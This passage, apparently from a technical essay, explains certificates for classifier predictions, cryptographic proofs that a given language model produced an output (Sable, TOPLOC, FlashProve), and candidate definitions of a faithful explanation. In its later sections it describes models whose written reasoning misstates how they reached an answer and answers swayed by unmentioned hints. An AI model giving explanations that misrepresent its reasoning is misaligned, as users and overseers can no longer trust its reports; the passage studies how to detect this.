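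Suppose the items are points in the plane, and H contains every rule that draws a straight line and labels one side positive. First let b be 0. The training data include three positive points, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the new point is (1, 1), which lies inside their triangle:

(1, 1) = ½ (0, 0) + ¼ (4, 0) + ¼ (0, 4).

A straight-line rule computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates and labels a point positive if the sum reaches some threshold. If the sum reaches the threshold at all three corners, it also reaches it at any average of them. Every straight-line rule that gets the three corners right must therefore label (1, 1) positive.

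A checker confirms that the three points are in the training data with positive labels, that the weights ½, ¼ and ¼ are not negative and add up to 1, and that the weighted average of the points equals the new point. If the new point lies in the convex hull of the positive points, three of them are always enough, even if the data contains a million. With d coordinates instead of two, d + 1 points are enough.

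Both assumptions matter. Suppose the true rule labels points within distance 1 of (1, 1) negative and all others positive. The three corners are then positive and the certificate still passes, but (1, 1) is negative. This can happen because the true rule isn't a straight line and so isn't in H.

If one training label may be wrong, so that b is 1, the three corners no longer suffice. The rule "positive if the coordinates add up to at least 3" makes one mistake, at (0, 0), and labels (1, 1) negative. Four positive points at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), are enough. The point (1, 1) is the midpoint of both diagonals, and a rule that makes at most one mistake labels both ends of at least one diagonal correctly, so it also labels (1, 1) positive.

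Some points have no certificate. With the original three corners, some straight-line rules that fit the data label (3, 3) positive and others label it negative. More data might settle the label, and Blum and colleagues prove bounds on how much data is needed for a given point. They also determine the worst-case size of the smallest certificate for each class of rules.

They call the subset an explanation, but it explains why the label is right, not why a particular program gave it. If the program uses a straight-line rule and gets the three corners right, the certificate does show that the program had to label (1, 1) positive, but not which examples shaped the rule. A choice of H would also be hard to justify for a large language model, since nobody knows a simple class that contains the true answers to everything users ask.

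### Proof that a given model produced the output

Users of an online model usually can't tell which model wrote the reply. The provider could run a cheaper one or cut an answer short. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves that a particular model produced a particular output. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher of a model releases a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that training has set. Anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute the fingerprint.
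2. The user sends a prompt and a random number, which determines any random choices the model makes.
3. The server runs the model and returns the reply with a proof.
4. The user's program checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt, the random number and the reply. It doesn't need the weights.

The proof relies largely on sumcheck, which lets the user's program confirm huge sums without recomputing them. Under standard assumptions about hash functions, Solberg puts a cheating server's chance of success at about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each hash it computes.

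The statement to be proved has to be exact. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so the results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. If that variation changes one token, everything after it can change too. Sable therefore uses a version of the model that works only with whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The statement also specifies when the reply must end, because otherwise the first half of a valid reply would pass.

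The table shows measurements on a single graphics processor. The token counts include the prompt, and in each case the model generated only the last 16 tokens. A single processor core checked the proofs.

| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 seconds |
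| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 seconds | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 seconds | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 seconds |

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token proof cost about 6.4 cents. The whole-number version is also slightly less accurate than the original, scoring 81.8% on the MMLU question set compared with 83.2%. Its top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the provider has to serve that version.

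*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that proves a result lies within a stated distance of the exact value, even though the prover and the verifier both round. For a language model, this guarantee might not determine the text, because a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs much less computation but doesn't provide the strict guarantee. It stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for 4,096. The person checking the fingerprint needs a copy of the model and gets statistical evidence that the values match.

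Sable suits only models whose weights are public, because each proof reveals a little about them. Solberg estimates that a client could reconstruct all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to cover commercial models whose providers keep the weights, the system prompt and the reasoning secret. A user could then confirm that the provider used the advertised amount of computation on reasoning without seeing the reasoning itself. Song, an independent researcher, lists part of the argument for the system's secrecy as unfinished.

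A proof of inference shows that a model with fixed weights produced the output, but not that the output is true. If the model wrongly answers that 8,051 is prime, an honest server can still prove that the model gave that answer. If the model recalls the factors 83 and 97 but claims to have found them using a difference of two squares, the proof shows only that it wrote both the answer and the false explanation.

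Some systems use a second model to write or summarise the reasoning after the first has answered. If the user receives the whole output and a proof that covers it, they can be sure that the explanation and the answer came from the same run of the same model.

### What a certificate of faithfulness would have to state

The argument that a certificate can't establish faithfulness assumed that different internal processes could produce the same answer and certificate. A proof of inference removes much of that freedom, because it fixes the model, the input and every step of the calculation. But the calculation consists of billions of multiplications, and an explanation says something like "I noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7²". A certificate of faithfulness would have to prove a statement with two parts:

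1. The model with this fingerprint, given question x, writes explanation e and answer y.
2. The relation R holds between e and the calculation that produced y.

Sable can already prove the first part for the models it supports. Proving the second part requires a formal definition of R that researchers agree captures what they mean by faithfulness, and there are several candidate definitions.

One possible definition, which compares inputs as the hint experiments do, is that an explanation is unfaithful if removing something it doesn't mention from the prompt changes the answer. Two proofs of inference, one for a prompt with a professor's suggestion and one for the same prompt without it, would certify that the answer changed and would take about three minutes to produce at Solberg's speeds. Certifying that an explanation is faithful would be much harder, because the proof would have to rule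 out every unmentioned influence. The definition would also have to allow for answers that change by chance and specify exactly what counts as a mention, since Young's classifiers gave different results on this.

Another definition compares the model's answers to different questions. If the model factors 8,051 by looking for a difference of two squares, it should also be able to factor 8,633, which is 93² − 4². Testing 59 such numbers picked at random would give a user a 95% chance of detecting a failure rate above 5%. Proofs of inference for all 59 would cost about $4 if each run had 4,096 tokens. A model that had only memorised that 8,051 is 83 × 97 would almost certainly fail. But a model that tries dividing by one prime after another could also pass, and a model might use different methods for 8,633 and 8,051.

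A third definition would require each step of the explanation to correspond to some of the model's internal values during the run, and later values to depend on them as the explanation says. A proof of inference already covers all these values, so a checker could in principle test such a claim. But first someone has to decide which values represent "90² − 7²", and others have to accept that choice.

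Liu and colleagues' measure of how much the steps of a trace depend on each other could form part of such a definition, and proofs of inference could certify the model runs used to compute the measure. But the measure can miss a memorised answer, so the certificate could guarantee that a trace scored well without showing that the explanation was faithful.
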